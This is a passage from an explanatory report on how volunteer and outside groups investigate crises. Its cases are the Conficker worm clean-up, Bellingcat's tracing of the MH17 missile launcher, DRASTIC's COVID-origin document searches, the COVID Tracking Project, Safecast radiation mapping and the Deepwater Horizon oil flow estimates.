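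The members judged the clean-up of infected computers a failure, and some called the failure "absolute" or "complete". A year after the worm appeared, between five and thirteen million machines still had version A or B. The range is wide because sinkholes count internet addresses, and one address can stand for many machines. They counted about six million addresses. Infections with version C had fallen from over a million internet addresses in April 2009 to between 300,000 and 400,000 in December. One member thought the group should never have attempted the clean-up because it was impossible. Others wished it had started earlier and contacted internet providers more systematically.

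Most of the burden fell on volunteers, many of whom worked nights and weekends on top of full-time jobs. Several described burnout. Interviewees thought that a few paid staff, at most four or five, could have handled the daily tasks. One said that Zeus, another piece of criminal software, grew so large partly because "we were all working on Conficker".

### Trust and secrecy

ICANN's *Conficker Summary and Review*, a June 2009 slide deck, describes trust as critical to the cooperation. Most core members had worked together before, so they didn't have to spend weeks checking each other's credentials and negotiating terms. Relying on these existing relationships also kept people out, and one researcher who joined more than a month after the group formed told interviewers that "nobody invited us".

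Opening up the group also created risks. By late March its email list had at least 300 people on it, and some members feared that the worm's author was reading it. The group split into smaller teams, and about a dozen largely self-selected people made the key decisions.

The group also tried to control what others published. It asked for cuts to a technical analysis of the worm by the Honeynet Project, a security research organisation. The Honeynet Project's *KYE Conficker* notes that the original paper had explained exploitable flaws in the worm. The group had good reason to be cautious, since some members worried that other criminals or a government might hijack the botnet. But outsiders had to trust that it withheld only what was dangerous.

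Secrecy can also damage the evidence. Members complained that officials had copied their research into classified briefings without credit. One pointed out that this was more than discourteous, because early findings needed a second team to confirm them. An official who read the same analysis in two places without a named author could mistake it for two separate findings.

It is harder to show that members were reluctant to criticise each other. Microsoft made the vulnerable software, led the group informally in its early months and ran its publicity. The report's summary of recommendations covers the group's structure, its data and its relations with government, but includes no changes for software makers. This may be only because DHS had commissioned a study of the group, not of Windows. Still, the group was badly placed to investigate Microsoft because it needed the company's help every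 day.

No one outside the group supervised its conduct either. Members took down websites that looked suspicious, occasionally including a legitimate one. The few owners who complained got their sites back quickly, but they had no regulator to appeal to.

### DELVE and RAMP

During the pandemic the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, convened two groups that drew on its standing among scientists. In Data Evaluation and Learning for Viral Epidemics (DELVE), researchers from several disciplines reviewed evidence on pandemic policy and published their own judgements. Rapid Assistance in Modelling the Pandemic (RAMP) mainly recruited mathematical modellers from other fields to help the teams already modelling the epidemic. In *DELVE group publishes evidence paper on the use of face masks* (2020), the Society described DELVE as independent and said the group's views were not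 necessarily its own.

DELVE published its report on face masks on 4 May 2020, six weeks into the first lockdown. It concluded that masks, including home-made ones, could be an important tool against the virus, mainly by stopping infected people from passing it on. Many of those people have no symptoms and do not know they are infected. DELVE wanted standards for home-made masks and a secure supply of surgical ones for health workers.

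The Independent's *Coronavirus* reported that the paper, which DELVE had submitted to government advisers, had divided scientists. The article's subheading attributed the call for masks to "government advisers", apparently meaning DELVE. Independent SAGE's reports caused similar confusion that month.

The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to review of evidence on face masks and face coverings* collected comments from six scientists. Ben Killingley, a hospital consultant in infectious diseases, called DELVE's report "overly optimistic". He said it relied on laboratory evidence of how well fabric filters the virus and largely ignored studies of people wearing masks, which showed little effect outside healthcare. He conceded that most of those studies measured whether masks protect the wearer, which was not DELVE's main claim. Antonio Lazzarino of University College London wanted randomised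 trials, or at least studies that followed comparison groups, before governments changed the behaviour of billions of people. He thought masks would do more harm than good. Simon Clarke, a microbiologist at the University of Reading, said the report contained valid opinions but no new evidence.

Trish Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, praised the handling of the evidence and noted that DELVE had included very recent studies. Babak Javid, an infectious disease specialist, also welcomed the report and disclosed that DELVE had cited one of his papers.

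Much of this was a disagreement about how much evidence is needed to justify a cheap precaution in an emergency. Killingley also accused DELVE of misdescribing the existing evidence.

On 7 July, *Report on Face Masks for the General Public* (Edelstein and Ramakrishnan, 2020) updated DELVE's review. According to the Royal Society (2020), the update contained more evidence that face coverings reduce transmission and new evidence that they might also protect the wearer. Edelstein and Ramakrishnan were writing for DELVE, so their support for its earlier conclusion is not independent. The response of Simon Clarke, a critic of DELVE, is more telling. In a University of Reading statement, he said the update and a companion review of behaviour offered "good new evidence for policymakers", though he repeated that other scientists had widely criticised the May report. Clarke took DELVE's conclusion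 more seriously than he had two months earlier, but DELVE had exposed itself to fair criticism by publishing before the evidence was strong.

### The CTI League

The Cyber Threat Intelligence (CTI) League formed on 14 March 2020 to protect hospitals from hackers exploiting the pandemic. Menn (2020) reported for Reuters that month that it had nearly 400 volunteers, some in senior posts at Microsoft and Amazon. The CTI League (2020) reported more than 1,400 members in 76 countries about a month after it formed. Its managers vetted every member. About 10 percent of members worked for governments and another 6 percent for national computer emergency teams, so a volunteer who found a problem could often pass it straight to someone with authority to act.

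The League said it had found more than 2,000 vulnerabilities in hospitals, other health facilities and their suppliers. It notified the organisations or the relevant authorities, but did not report how many fixed the problem. Its volunteers also asked internet companies to remove 2,833 malicious items, nearly all of them web addresses. The League's short summary described these as criminal assets that it had "helped lawfully take down", but some companies may have refused, so the full report's wording is safer. Both counts are better measures of the volunteers' effort than of improvements in hospital security.

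The League published lists of malicious addresses so that anyone could block them, and kept a separate members-only database of vulnerabilities and other sensitive material. This seems right, because a public list of hospitals' weak points would help attackers.

On 8 April the League expanded its remit to include disinformation. One campaign on its list was the false claim that 5G phone equipment spread COVID-19. The others were calls to break quarantine, a rally at the Alamo in Texas and the "Operation Gridlock" protests, in which drivers blocked streets. The League's report does not specify what, if anything, its members did about them. Organising a protest against a lockdown is political activity, and a vetted group with police and government members was now monitoring it. People who had trusted the League to protect hospitals had not necessarily agreed to this monitoring.

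### The US Cyber Safety Review Board

The US government tried to get the benefits of these networks within an official body, the Cyber Safety Review Board. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and DHS set it up in February 2022 with 15 members from government and industry. The chair, Robert Silvers, was a DHS official, and the deputy chair, Heather Adkins, was a security executive at Google. The president or the homeland security secretary decided which incidents the board reviewed, whereas Independent SAGE could choose its own topics.

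The Cyber Safety Review Board first examined Log4j, free software that records what a program does. Developers had built it into thousands of products, often without keeping track of where. In December 2021 the public learned of a flaw that let attackers take over a system. The Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) drew on nearly 80 organisations and individuals, all of whom took part voluntarily. The Board found that attackers had used the flaw less than many experts predicted, though it warned that nobody had authoritative figures. It called Log4j an "endemic vulnerability" that would remain in systems for perhaps a decade or longer, and made 19 recommendations.

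The Board told companies that it was not a regulator and was not focused on assigning blame, which probably helped it get answers. In its *Review of the Inaugural Proceedings* (October 2022), it admitted that Log4j had been an "easy" case for cooperation, because the flaw affected thousands of organisations and few of them faced investigation over it. Even so, some refused to provide all or part of what the Board requested. The Board expected more trouble when an incident involved a single company with something to hide, and asked Congress for a limited power to issue subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for evidence. A US subpoena would not have made the Chinese government answer the Board's question about whether it had punished Alibaba, whose engineer first reported the flaw.

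The review took 136 days, although the president had ordered it finished in 90. DHS had promised five full-time staff, but the Board's members, all senior executives, were filling the gaps in their own time. Despite its official backing, the Board relied on overworked volunteers, as the Conficker group had.

The members' employers could also create conflicts of interest. An executive might have to judge a competitor or a customer, and a DHS official might have to judge DHS. The Board adopted conflict-of-interest procedures and recommended no change to who could join, but its members were assessing their own arrangements. In 2024 it published a harsh review of Microsoft's security after Chinese hackers broke into US officials' email accounts. The review showed that the Board could criticise a large company, but it doesn't settle whether conflicts of interest affected the Board's judgment,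 because members from Microsoft's rivals may have found it easier to be harsh about Microsoft.

The government was the greater threat to the Board's work. DHS cited a commitment to ending "the misuse of resources" in an internal memo on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office, and dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, according to Defense One's *DHS guts cyber review board as Trump moves against ‘misuse of resources’* (2025). The Board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hack of US telecommunications companies. According to a letter published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025), the removals significantly affected this investigation. *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), by a former member of another DHS committee, predicted that the replacements would tell DHS what it wanted to hear. At his confirmation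 hearing in February, the department's deputy secretary said it would reconstitute the Board "at the right time", according to Cybersecurity Dive. Senators were still asking for its return at the end of May.

No minister could have dismissed the Conficker group in this way, because no government had appointed it. Only groups that also lack official powers have this protection.

Two bills from late 2026 would create a new board. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes Senator Ed Markey's proposal for a five-member board with subpoena power. The Senate would confirm members for five-year terms, and no more than three could belong to one party. Like the old board, the new one would not assign legal fault. DiMolfetta (2026) reported on a second bill in November, in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*. Fixed terms might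 make it harder to dismiss all the members at once, but the president would still choose them.

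## How do volunteer open-source investigators establish facts?

Open-source investigators use public material, so they can investigate a company or government that tells them nothing. The Cyber Safety Review Board, by contrast, had to ask companies for evidence, and some refused.

The best-tested example is Bellingcat's investigation of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which a missile brought down over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. Pro-Russian separatists were fighting the Ukrainian army there, and Russia denied any involvement. By November, six people working for Bellingcat had traced the launcher to a Russian army brigade. Police and judges later used legal powers to examine the same question, a check that volunteers' work rarely gets.

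### Collecting the images and finding the originals

After the crash, people posted pictures of a Buk, a tracked vehicle that carries four anti-aircraft missiles, travelling on a lorry through separatist territory. An investigator's first job is to save such posts, because they can disappear. Human Rights Watch found that 11 percent of the social media posts its own reports had cited over 13 years were gone. Bellingcat's *Origin of the Separatists Buk* (2014) contains a dead link to a tweet that gave 11:40am as the time of one video. The team could not confirm that time. Bellingcat's later reports put an archived copy beside most links to soldiers' photographs. Researchers have also studied material other than pictures, such as the public traces that OpenAI's agents left.

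Investigators next look for the earliest and best copy of a picture, since an old one can resurface as news. The earliest copy Bellingcat could find of a photograph from the town of Torez was posted at 8:09pm on the day of the crash, though the team suspected that an earlier post on a local page had been deleted. The news agency Storyful asked the magazine *Paris Match* about a picture it had published. The magazine replied that someone had taken the photograph at about 11am and that no better version existed. But the picture was a frame from a video, which police obtained in 2015, according to the Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Investigation into the main scenario* (2020). This did not undermine Bellingcat's use of the picture, but the video file gave police a date, a time and a GPS position that the volunteers never had.

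### Fixing the place and the time

Geolocation means finding where someone took a picture by comparing fixed features, such as buildings, road junctions and street lamps, with satellite images and street-level photographs. On the day of the crash, Bellingcat published the location of a video showing the Buk in Snizhne.

Another video showed the Buk with at least one missile missing, and where it was filmed became a public dispute. On 21 July Russia's Ministry of Defence said the footage came from a town under Ukrainian control, and cited as proof a car dealership's address on a billboard in the background. Three days later Bellingcat pointed to a local resident's clear photograph of the billboard, which did not show that address. The billboard stood in separatist-held Luhansk. Dutch investigators later independently identified the same location, using a building with gold domes, a reddish-brown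 roof and a mast.

Investigators can use shadows to estimate the time of day. A vertical object of height *h* on level ground casts a shadow of length *h* / tan *a*, where *a* is the sun's angle above the horizon. The shadow's direction is often more useful than its length, because an investigator who knows the location can compare the direction with a road or wall on a map. At around 12:30pm local time on 17 July, the sun in Torez was due south and about 63 degrees above the horizon, so a three-metre pole would have cast a shadow about one and a half metres long, pointing north. Bellingcat estimated from the shadows that the Torez photograph was taken at about 12:30pm.

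Shadows cannot establish a picture's date. The sun takes almost the same path on 26 May as on 17 July, so pictures from the two days would show the same shadows at nearly the same time. The date has to come from other evidence, such as tweets. At 12:07, 12:15 and 12:26pm, about four hours before the crash, local people tweeted that a missile launcher was passing through Torez, so they cannot have invented the sightings in response to the crash. The times on these tweets have to be read carefully, because Twitter showed US Pacific time to users who had not logged in.

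Dutch investigators could check the Luhansk video better because they had the camera. The file's metadata gave a recording time of 4:50am on 18 July, while the Dutch meteorological institute estimated from the light that it was filmed between 4:03 and 4:42am.

### Linking the launcher to a brigade

Investigators connected the sightings in Ukraine through the lorry that carried the Buk. It had a white cab, a red trailer and a board with a phone number. *Paris Match* rang the number, and the owner said that separatists had stolen the lorry and that there was no other like it in the region. The pictures show it going east from Donetsk through Zuhres and Torez to Snizhne, where the Buk came off the trailer and drove south. The Luhansk video shows the Buk back on the trailer the next morning.

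Bellingcat then looked for the same Buk elsewhere. The team found 16 videos, filmed by Russian residents between 23 and 25 June, of a military convoy travelling from Kursk to Millerovo, near the Ukrainian border. Number plates in the videos matched those in photographs posted online by soldiers of the Kursk-based 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade. Eight of the videos show a Buk whose number began with 3 and ended with 2. The middle digit was illegible, so the team called the vehicle 3x2.

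Bellingcat matched 3x2 to the Buk in the *Paris Match* picture by its painted markings and its side skirt, a metal panel above the tracks that gets bent in use. Soldiers do not paint markings in exactly the same place on every vehicle, so the team corrected the picture's perspective, laid it over an image of 3x2 and found that the markings lined up. The team also traced the lower edge of the side skirt and compared this line, which it called a fingerprint, with the lines from several other Buks. The line for 3x2 was the closest, but it differed at one point. Bellingcat reasoned that the metal there must stick outwards. The Russian videos were a fair test of this because they might have shown an undamaged panel, and two of them showed exactly that damage.

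The match still relied on the team's visual judgement and a handful of comparison vehicles. The features used to identify a vehicle can also change. A 2010 photograph of a Buk numbered 332 was in the comparison set and did not match, but Bellingcat's *The lost digit* (2016) concluded that 3x2 was number 332 and that soldiers had probably replaced the damaged skirt after 2010.

The 2016 argument started from the brigade's numbering system. The first digit gives the battalion, the second the battery within it, and the third the vehicle's position. Each battalion had three batteries, so the missing middle digit had to be 1, 2 or 3. The team then used old photographs from soldiers' social media accounts to compare 3x2 with the three candidates, and also compared it with the Buk filmed in Ukraine.

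| Feature of 3x2 | 312 | 322 | 332 | Buk filmed in Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wheel without spokes, on the right side | No | No | Yes | Yes, as far as visible |
| Dent in the left panel | No | No | Yes | Not visible |
| Layout of cables to the missile mount | No | No | Yes | Not visible |
| Spacing of the digits | No | No | Yes | Yes, as far as visible |
| Soot and oil at the exhaust | No | No | Partly | Yes |
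| White rail-transport marks | No | No | No | Yes |
| Damage to the side skirt | No | No | No | Yes |

Bellingcat published the mismatches along with the matches. It said soldiers had added the white marks for rail transport after the last available photograph of 332 was taken, which is plausible. But its conclusion used the word "undoubtedly", which seems too strong when two of the seven features needed an explanation. Dutch police still called the vehicle 3X2 in 2023, though they agreed that it came from the third battalion.

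### How the police and the courts tested the finding

Australia, Belgium, Malaysia, the Netherlands and Ukraine ran the criminal inquiry together as the Joint Investigation Team (JIT). In a May 2018 statement (Dutch Public Prosecution Service, 2018), the JIT concluded that the launcher came from the 53rd Brigade, three and a half years after Bellingcat had reached the same conclusion. The JIT acknowledged Bellingcat's earlier finding and explained that its own evidence had to stand up in court, which took a lot of time.

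The JIT used many of the same pictures as the volunteers, so its agreement with them isn't wholly independent. But it searched much more widely. It identified 15 features of the Buk filmed in Ukraine and looked for them in 2,481 images of similar launchers, mostly from Ukraine and Russia. Only 3X2 had all 15. The JIT also had evidence that volunteers couldn't get, including intercepted phone calls and the movements of phones between masts.

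Official investigators sometimes had much better evidence than the volunteers. Bellingcat could not be sure that one wheel had no spokes, because the Torez photograph was too blurred. The JIT had a video from Torez in which that wheel cast a wider shadow than the others. Investigators made 3D scans of both kinds of wheel, simulated the sunlight at that place and time, and confirmed that the wheel had no spokes.

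In September 2018 the Russian Ministry of Defence claimed that the pictures were fakes, because lines that should be parallel in reality did not converge on a single point in the images. Four years earlier it had treated the Luhansk video as genuine. The Netherlands Forensic Institute replied that the test works only on lines known to be parallel, and that a tilted vehicle filmed from a moving car has few such lines. When several of its experts tried the test on one image, each got a different result. The institute's experts found no sign of manipulation.

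In November 2022 a Dutch court convicted three separatist leaders in their absence of murdering everyone on board Flight MH17 and acquitted a fourth man. The District Court of The Hague's *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing* (2022) records that a Buk brought from Russia fired the missile from a field near Pervomaiskyi, south of Snizhne. The judges accepted the pictures as authentic but also relied on phone intercepts, a witness who had served with the separatists, and missile fragments from the wreckage and a crew member's body. The defence objected that much of the evidence came from Ukraine's security service. The judges replied that prosecutors had disclosed this and checked the material.

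The court confirmed Bellingcat's account of the launcher's route and its Russian origin. According to the Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *JIT MH17* (2023), the JIT's investigation, not the court, linked the launcher to the 53rd Brigade. In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the downing of MH17, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *European Court of Human Rights* (2025).

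The judges gave no weight to a rival calculation of the launch site by Almaz-Antey, the Russian state company that makes the Buk, because other experts could not follow or repeat its method. They said the company's interest in the outcome did not by itself make its findings worthless. Bellingcat's reports would be easier to follow and repeat, since they link to the source pictures and set out each comparison.

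Nobody has established who fired the missile or why. The Netherlands Police's *Transcript of press conference JIT MH17 on 8 February 2023* (2023) reports that investigators had exhausted their leads on the crew and lacked the evidence to prosecute anyone else. In 2022 Twitter users circulated the names and photographs of four soldiers who had supposedly shot down the plane. The JIT obtained the information behind the posts and found no indication that the four were involved.

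Misidentifying a person, unlike misidentifying a vehicle, can do serious damage, as internet users showed when they named the wrong suspect in the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. Bellingcat's *MH17* (2016), a study of the brigade's soldiers, therefore changed their names and blurred their faces, though Bellingcat gave the JIT an uncensored version. Readers could not repeat that part of the work, which seems a reasonable tradeoff for protecting people who might have had nothing to do with the crash.

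### DRASTIC and the origin of COVID-19

DRASTIC, short for Decentralized Radical Autonomous Search Team Investigating COVID-19, was a loose collective that formed on Twitter in 2020. Some members used their own names and others used pseudonyms. They suspected that the virus might have come from research in Wuhan, the Chinese city with the first known outbreak, and searched for documents that could show whether it had.

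Several of DRASTIC's finds were genuine and important. In early 2020, the Wuhan Institute of Virology announced that it held the genetic sequence of a bat virus, RaTG13, that was 96 percent identical to the virus causing COVID-19. A DRASTIC member found a Chinese master's thesis about six men who fell ill in 2012 after clearing bat droppings from a mine in Yunnan province. Three of them died. Members worked out that RaTG13 came from the same mine, and the institute confirmed this in November 2020 in an addendum to its paper in *Nature*.

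In September 2021 DRASTIC published a leaked 2018 grant proposal called DEFUSE. In it, EcoHealth Alliance, a US nonprofit that worked with the Wuhan institute, asked DARPA, the US military's research agency, for money to study bat coronaviruses. The plan included inserting cleavage sites, short sequences that can help a virus enter human cells. The virus that causes COVID-19 has such a site, and its closest known relatives do not. DARPA turned the proposal down.

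Some members concluded from such material that the virus had escaped from a laboratory, and some that scientists had engineered it. The documents do not establish either claim. RaTG13 differs from the COVID-19 virus at more than 1,100 positions in its genetic code, far too many for it to be the direct parent. A rejected proposal describes work that scientists wanted to do, but EcoHealth said that nobody carried it out. People who favour a laboratory origin reply that laboratories often begin work before they have a grant, and that the Wuhan institute has not opened its records. That is a fair reason to want the records, but not evidence of what they contain.

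Scientists who favour an animal origin of COVID-19 rely mainly on the earliest known patients, many of whom lived near a Wuhan market that sold live mammals. Critics answer that doctors may have found those patients because they were looking for people connected with the market. In 2022 Worobey and colleagues replied in *Science* that even patients with no known link to the market lived unusually close to it. The critics do not accept that this removes the bias.

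The World Health Organization's Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens concluded in June 2025 that the weight of the available evidence suggests SARS-CoV-2 spread to humans from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. It also said that China had not supplied much of the information the group had requested, including hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients and details of the Wuhan laboratories' work and safety. Without this information, the group could neither properly investigate a laboratory accident nor rule one out, and the question remains open.

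During this debate, virologists who argued for an animal origin received death threats, as did EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak. In a 2021 *Nature* survey of 321 scientists who had spoken to the media about COVID-19, 15 percent reported death threats. The survey covered all aspects of the pandemic, and scientists who had been abused may have been more likely to respond. Much of the abuse was anonymous, so it is hard to tell how much DRASTIC's posts contributed. But a group that publicly suggests named researchers caused a pandemic should expect some readers to harass those researchers.

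DRASTIC's best finds were documents that others could check. The MH17 investigators could also check their interpretation of the evidence, because they had dozens of pictures of the event itself. No comparable public record exists of the first COVID-19 infections.

### The Berkeley Protocol

Volunteers had no common standard for this work until 2020, when the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, and the UN human rights office released the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*. They wrote it mainly for people whose findings might reach a court.

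Under the Protocol, an investigator who collects a web page should keep its address, its source code, an image of the whole page and any embedded files, with a record of who collected it and when. The investigator should also compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A matching hash years later shows that the file has not changed since collection, but not that it was genuine when collected, so the Protocol separates preservation from verification.

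Investigators verify an item by checking who posted it and whether that person could have made it. They also examine the file for technical data and signs of editing, and check whether what it shows fits the claimed place and time. Bellingcat's 2014 work was strongest on the content of the pictures. The JIT could examine the files much more thoroughly because it had the Luhansk camera and the original *Paris Match* video.

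Under the Protocol, investigators should also consider several explanations, collect no more personal data than they need, and think about the safety of anyone they identify. The JIT considered several explanations when it investigated whether a fighter aircraft, a bomb on board or a Ukrainian Buk had destroyed MH17. DRASTIC had no such shared procedure, and its members drew conclusions of very different strength from the same documents. The Protocol is voluntary, though, and keeping full records of every page is demanding for people working in their evenings.

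### Whose evidence gets seen

Careful verification can't fill gaps where nobody took pictures. *Open Source Information's Blind Spot* (McDermott, Koenig and Murray, 2021) describes how bias enters open-source investigations through unequal access to technology, investigators' expectations, and the algorithms that select search results. The paper is mainly conceptual, so it does not measure how often these biases change a conclusion.

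In a related 2013 study, Carpenter, Fuller and Roberts compared two lists of violent deaths in Iraq, one compiled mostly from press reports and the other from leaked US military records. Incidents that killed 20 or more people nearly always appeared in both lists, but fewer than a fifth of those with a single victim did. A list built from public reports can therefore describe large attacks accurately and still give a badly distorted picture of the war.

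In the MH17 case, too, a lack of pictures did not mean that nothing had happened. Dutch prosecutors found fewer witnesses, pictures and posts for the Buk's journey back to Russia than for its journey to the launch site, because it returned at night. In 2016, Bellingcat came close to treating missing pictures as proof of absence when it counted its failure to find a 2014 picture of a Ukrainian Buk with the white rail marks as supporting evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on how many Ukrainian Buks anyone had photographed and how thoroughly the team had searched.

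What investigators find also depends on where they look. Bellingcat compared 3x2 only with vehicles from the 53rd Brigade, because evidence from the convoy had already led it to that brigade. This was sensible, but the 2016 comparison could not have revealed a better match in another brigade. The JIT's search of 2,481 images was the stronger test. The problem is harder with the earliest COVID-19 patients, because nobody can go back and search the rest of Wuhan in December 2019.

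Volunteers choose their own subjects and tend to pick events with plenty of footage in languages they can read. Koenig and Egan, in *Power and Privilege* (2021), argue that open-source investigators have neglected sexual violence, partly because victims and perpetrators seldom post about it openly and partly because of who the investigators are. Investigators who do not know the slang or coded terms for it will miss posts that use them. Koenig and Egan recommend more varied teams and search terms developed with people who know the community. Both would help, but investigators still have to interview people about crimes that leave little trace online.

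## How do outsiders get data when the responsible organisation controls it?

The organisation at the centre of a technological crisis often holds the best evidence. In 2010, for example, only BP's underwater robots could film its leaking well. Bellingcat, by contrast, could trace the MH17 missile launcher because local people had filmed it on public roads. When the responsible organisation controls the data, outsiders have four main routes to it.

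| Route | What it requires | What it can show | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiling scattered public records | Many hands and careful notes | Totals, gaps and contradictions between sources | Anything the original sources never recorded |
| Taking measurements | Instruments, and a place the public can reach | Conditions outside the organisation's fence | Conditions inside it, and often the cause |
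| Forcing a release | Publicity, a legislature or a court | Some of the organisation's own evidence | Context that the organisation keeps back |
| Working by invitation | Consent from whoever controls access | Internal evidence of high quality | Whatever the host withholds or stops the visitors from publishing |

### Compiling public records

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped publishing anything like a complete daily count of COVID-19 tests on 29 February 2020, according to The Atlantic's *How Could the CDC Make That Mistake?* (2020). State and territorial health departments still published figures, but on 56 separate websites. Two journalists at the magazine, Alexis Madrigal and Robinson Meyer, had been keeping a tally. According to the Online Archive of California, their tally merged with another informal tally on 7 March to become the COVID Tracking Project.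 The project began with a few spreadsheets and about a dozen volunteers, according to its *Tech Partners* page.

The volunteers spent about three hours every afternoon copying figures by hand from the states' websites. They had software for this, but the COVID Tracking Project explains that states published the data in too many ways and kept changing how they did so. Some numbers appeared only in PDFs or live-streamed press conferences.

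The COVID Tracking Project's *Our Analysis* page lists two presidential administrations, the CDC, and the Food and Drug Administration among the project's users. It also counts more than 1,000 academic papers and 7,700 news stories that cited the project. These are the project's own counts, but citations are easy to check. The CDC could get figures directly from the states, so its use of a volunteer tally suggests the official system was poor.

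The project copied the data accurately. Wu, Mertens and colleagues (2020), in *Substantial underestimation of SARS-CoV-2 infection in the United States*, noted that on 18 April 2020 it had counted 721,245 cases and the CDC 720,630, a gap of less than 0.1 percent. However, both tallies came mostly from state health departments, so they missed the same infections, because tests were scarce and went mainly to people with serious symptoms. Wu and colleagues estimated that the number of infections was 3 to 20 times higher.

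States also defined the same measure differently, which mattered most for test positivity, the share of tests that come back positive. Suppose 1,000 people each visit a test centre twice, and 100 of them test positive once. A state that counts people gets a positivity of 10 percent, while a state that counts visits gets 5 percent. If the laboratory processes two swabs from each visit and the state counts swabs, positivity could be as low as 2.5 percent. According to the COVID Tracking Project's *Annotations on COVID-19 state data definitions as of March 7, 2021* (2022), a state's definitions could make the difference between a positivity of 5 and 20 percent, and the federal government gave no guidance on how to report. When the project changed the unit it used for four states in September 2020, that change alone added more than two million tests to the national total.

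The project therefore refused to publish positivity rates and warned against relying on them to justify policy, but others calculated them from its data. In August 2020, one such site listed Washington state's positivity rate as 100 percent because the state had stopped reporting its number of tests (Covid Exit Strategy, *Daily Log*, 2020).

In May 2020 Madrigal and Meyer used the project's figures in a report on a serious flaw in the CDC's data. The CDC was adding viral tests, which detect a current infection, to antibody tests, which detect a past one. WLRN, a Miami radio station, had reported this first, and the CDC confirmed it to The Atlantic. The agency had reported that 15 percent of viral tests were positive. After changing its description of the data, it added 630,205 tests, of which only about 8 percent were positive. Several states, including Pennsylvania, Georgia and Texas, were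 also mixing the tests, so the project's national totals had the same flaw. Those totals showed daily testing rising from 147,000 to 413,000 in a month, but no one could tell how much of the rise came from antibody tests.

Deaths were harder to compile than cases. Miller, Charepoo and colleagues compared five outside trackers, including their own, in *Reliability of COVID-19 data* (2022). The COVID Tracking Project's average agreement with the others was 0.88 for national cases and 0.64 for deaths, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement on deaths was lower partly because some trackers and states counted probable deaths and others did not. Inconsistent definitions remained a problem after the project stopped collecting data in March 2021. Many of the modellers and officials surveyed in *Data generation and modeling during COVID-19* (2026) complained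 about them.

### Taking measurements

Outsiders who compile existing data can only use what someone has recorded, but some groups take their own measurements. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, France's radiation protection service told the public that the fallout over the country posed no health risk. People who distrusted this assurance founded CRIIRAD, an association whose laboratory tests soil, water and food for radioactivity. It can test soil from a public path without official permission, and its surveys later mapped the caesium that Chernobyl had left across France.

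However, a map of caesium does not show whether the caesium made anyone ill. CRIIRAD and a group of thyroid patients brought a criminal complaint over the official reassurances, but the French courts ended the case in 2012 because scientists could not link the patients' illnesses to the fallout with certainty.

Safecast began in Japan in the weeks after the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011. Its volunteers build Geiger counters from kits and attach them to cars, and the counters log radiation levels and their own position as the volunteers drive. By 2018 it had about 3,000 devices and data from 90 countries. Anyone can download the readings. There were 50 million by the time of *Citizen monitoring during hazards*, one of several academic checks on the data.

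One worry was that amateurs might build the counters badly. Safecast's *About Calibration and the bGeigie Nano* reports that laboratories in the US, Germany, Austria and Japan had tested the standard model, and that its accuracy met the specification of ±10 percent typically and ±15 percent at most. But volunteers can produce a poor map even with a good counter if they use it wrongly or only drive along certain roads. Researchers can check the volunteers' map by comparing it with an official one. For example, *Potential of Crowdsourcing Approach on Monitoring Radioactivity in Fukushima Prefecture* (2017) divided the area into squares, averaged the readings in each and used regression to relate the volunteers' averages to the experts'.

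The US Department of Energy had surveyed the area from the air soon after the accident. *Citizen monitoring during hazards* found similar patterns in the volunteer and government maps. *Validating Safecast data* found a high correlation, but the official readings were generally higher. This may be because an aircraft averages over fields and woods, while the volunteers drove on roads, where rain washes some of the caesium away. Someone choosing between two villages could use either map, since both show which places are more contaminated, but someone comparing a single village with a safety limit would have to consider the difference in readings.

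Safecast's volunteers couldn't freely survey the power station. According to Safecast's *Drive of the Month*, data from the operator, TEPCO, showed more than 100 millisieverts an hour in many areas inside the reactor and turbine buildings. International guidelines allow a nuclear worker about 100 millisieverts in five years. Safecast offered to do a full independent survey of the site, but the official response was not encouraging.

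### Forcing a release: the Gulf oil spill

Officials did not publish how they arrived at their early figures of 1,000 and then 5,000 barrels of oil a day, and SkyTruth complained about this in *BP / Gulf Oil Spill* (May 2010).

At first, outside scientists had little data beyond satellite images and maps of the slick. To estimate the flow rate, they multiplied the slick's area by its thickness and divided by the number of days since the leak began. A layer of oil one micron (a thousandth of a millimetre) thick contains about six barrels per square kilometre. John Amos of SkyTruth got his lower figure of 5,000 barrels a day by assuming a thickness of one micron, which he took as the thinnest layer visible on the water. BP had said that 3 percent of the slick was about 100 microns thick. Including this raised the average thickness to about four microns and his estimate to 20,000. Ian MacDonald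 got 26,500 using a standard method for judging thickness from colour.

Both men assumed that all the oil was still on the surface, so they knew their figures were probably low. McNutt, Camilli and colleagues (2012) later concluded in *Review of flow rate estimates of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill* that just over two million barrels had stayed in the deep sea. That is about half the oil that escaped into the water, and satellites could not have detected it.

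Video of the leak allows a more direct calculation, because the flow of oil is the speed of the plume times the area of the opening times the fraction of the plume that is oil. The rest is mostly natural gas. The official figure apparently came from this sum as well, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill's *The Amount and Fate of the Oil*, a draft paper by the commission's staff. On 26 April a scientist at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) sent the response team an unsolicited note, warning that the leak was several times larger than 1,000 barrels a day. The scientist assumed an opening 40 centimetres across, a speed of 15 centimetres a second and a plume that was half oil:

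0.126 m² × 0.15 m/s × 0.5 ≈ 0.0094 m³ a second ≈ 5,100 barrels a day

The scientist thought the speed could be anything from 7 to 30 centimetres a second, which would give between 2,400 and 10,000 barrels. The note described the estimate as very rough and left out a second leak at a kink in the pipe. Officials kept their figure of 5,000 barrels for a month.

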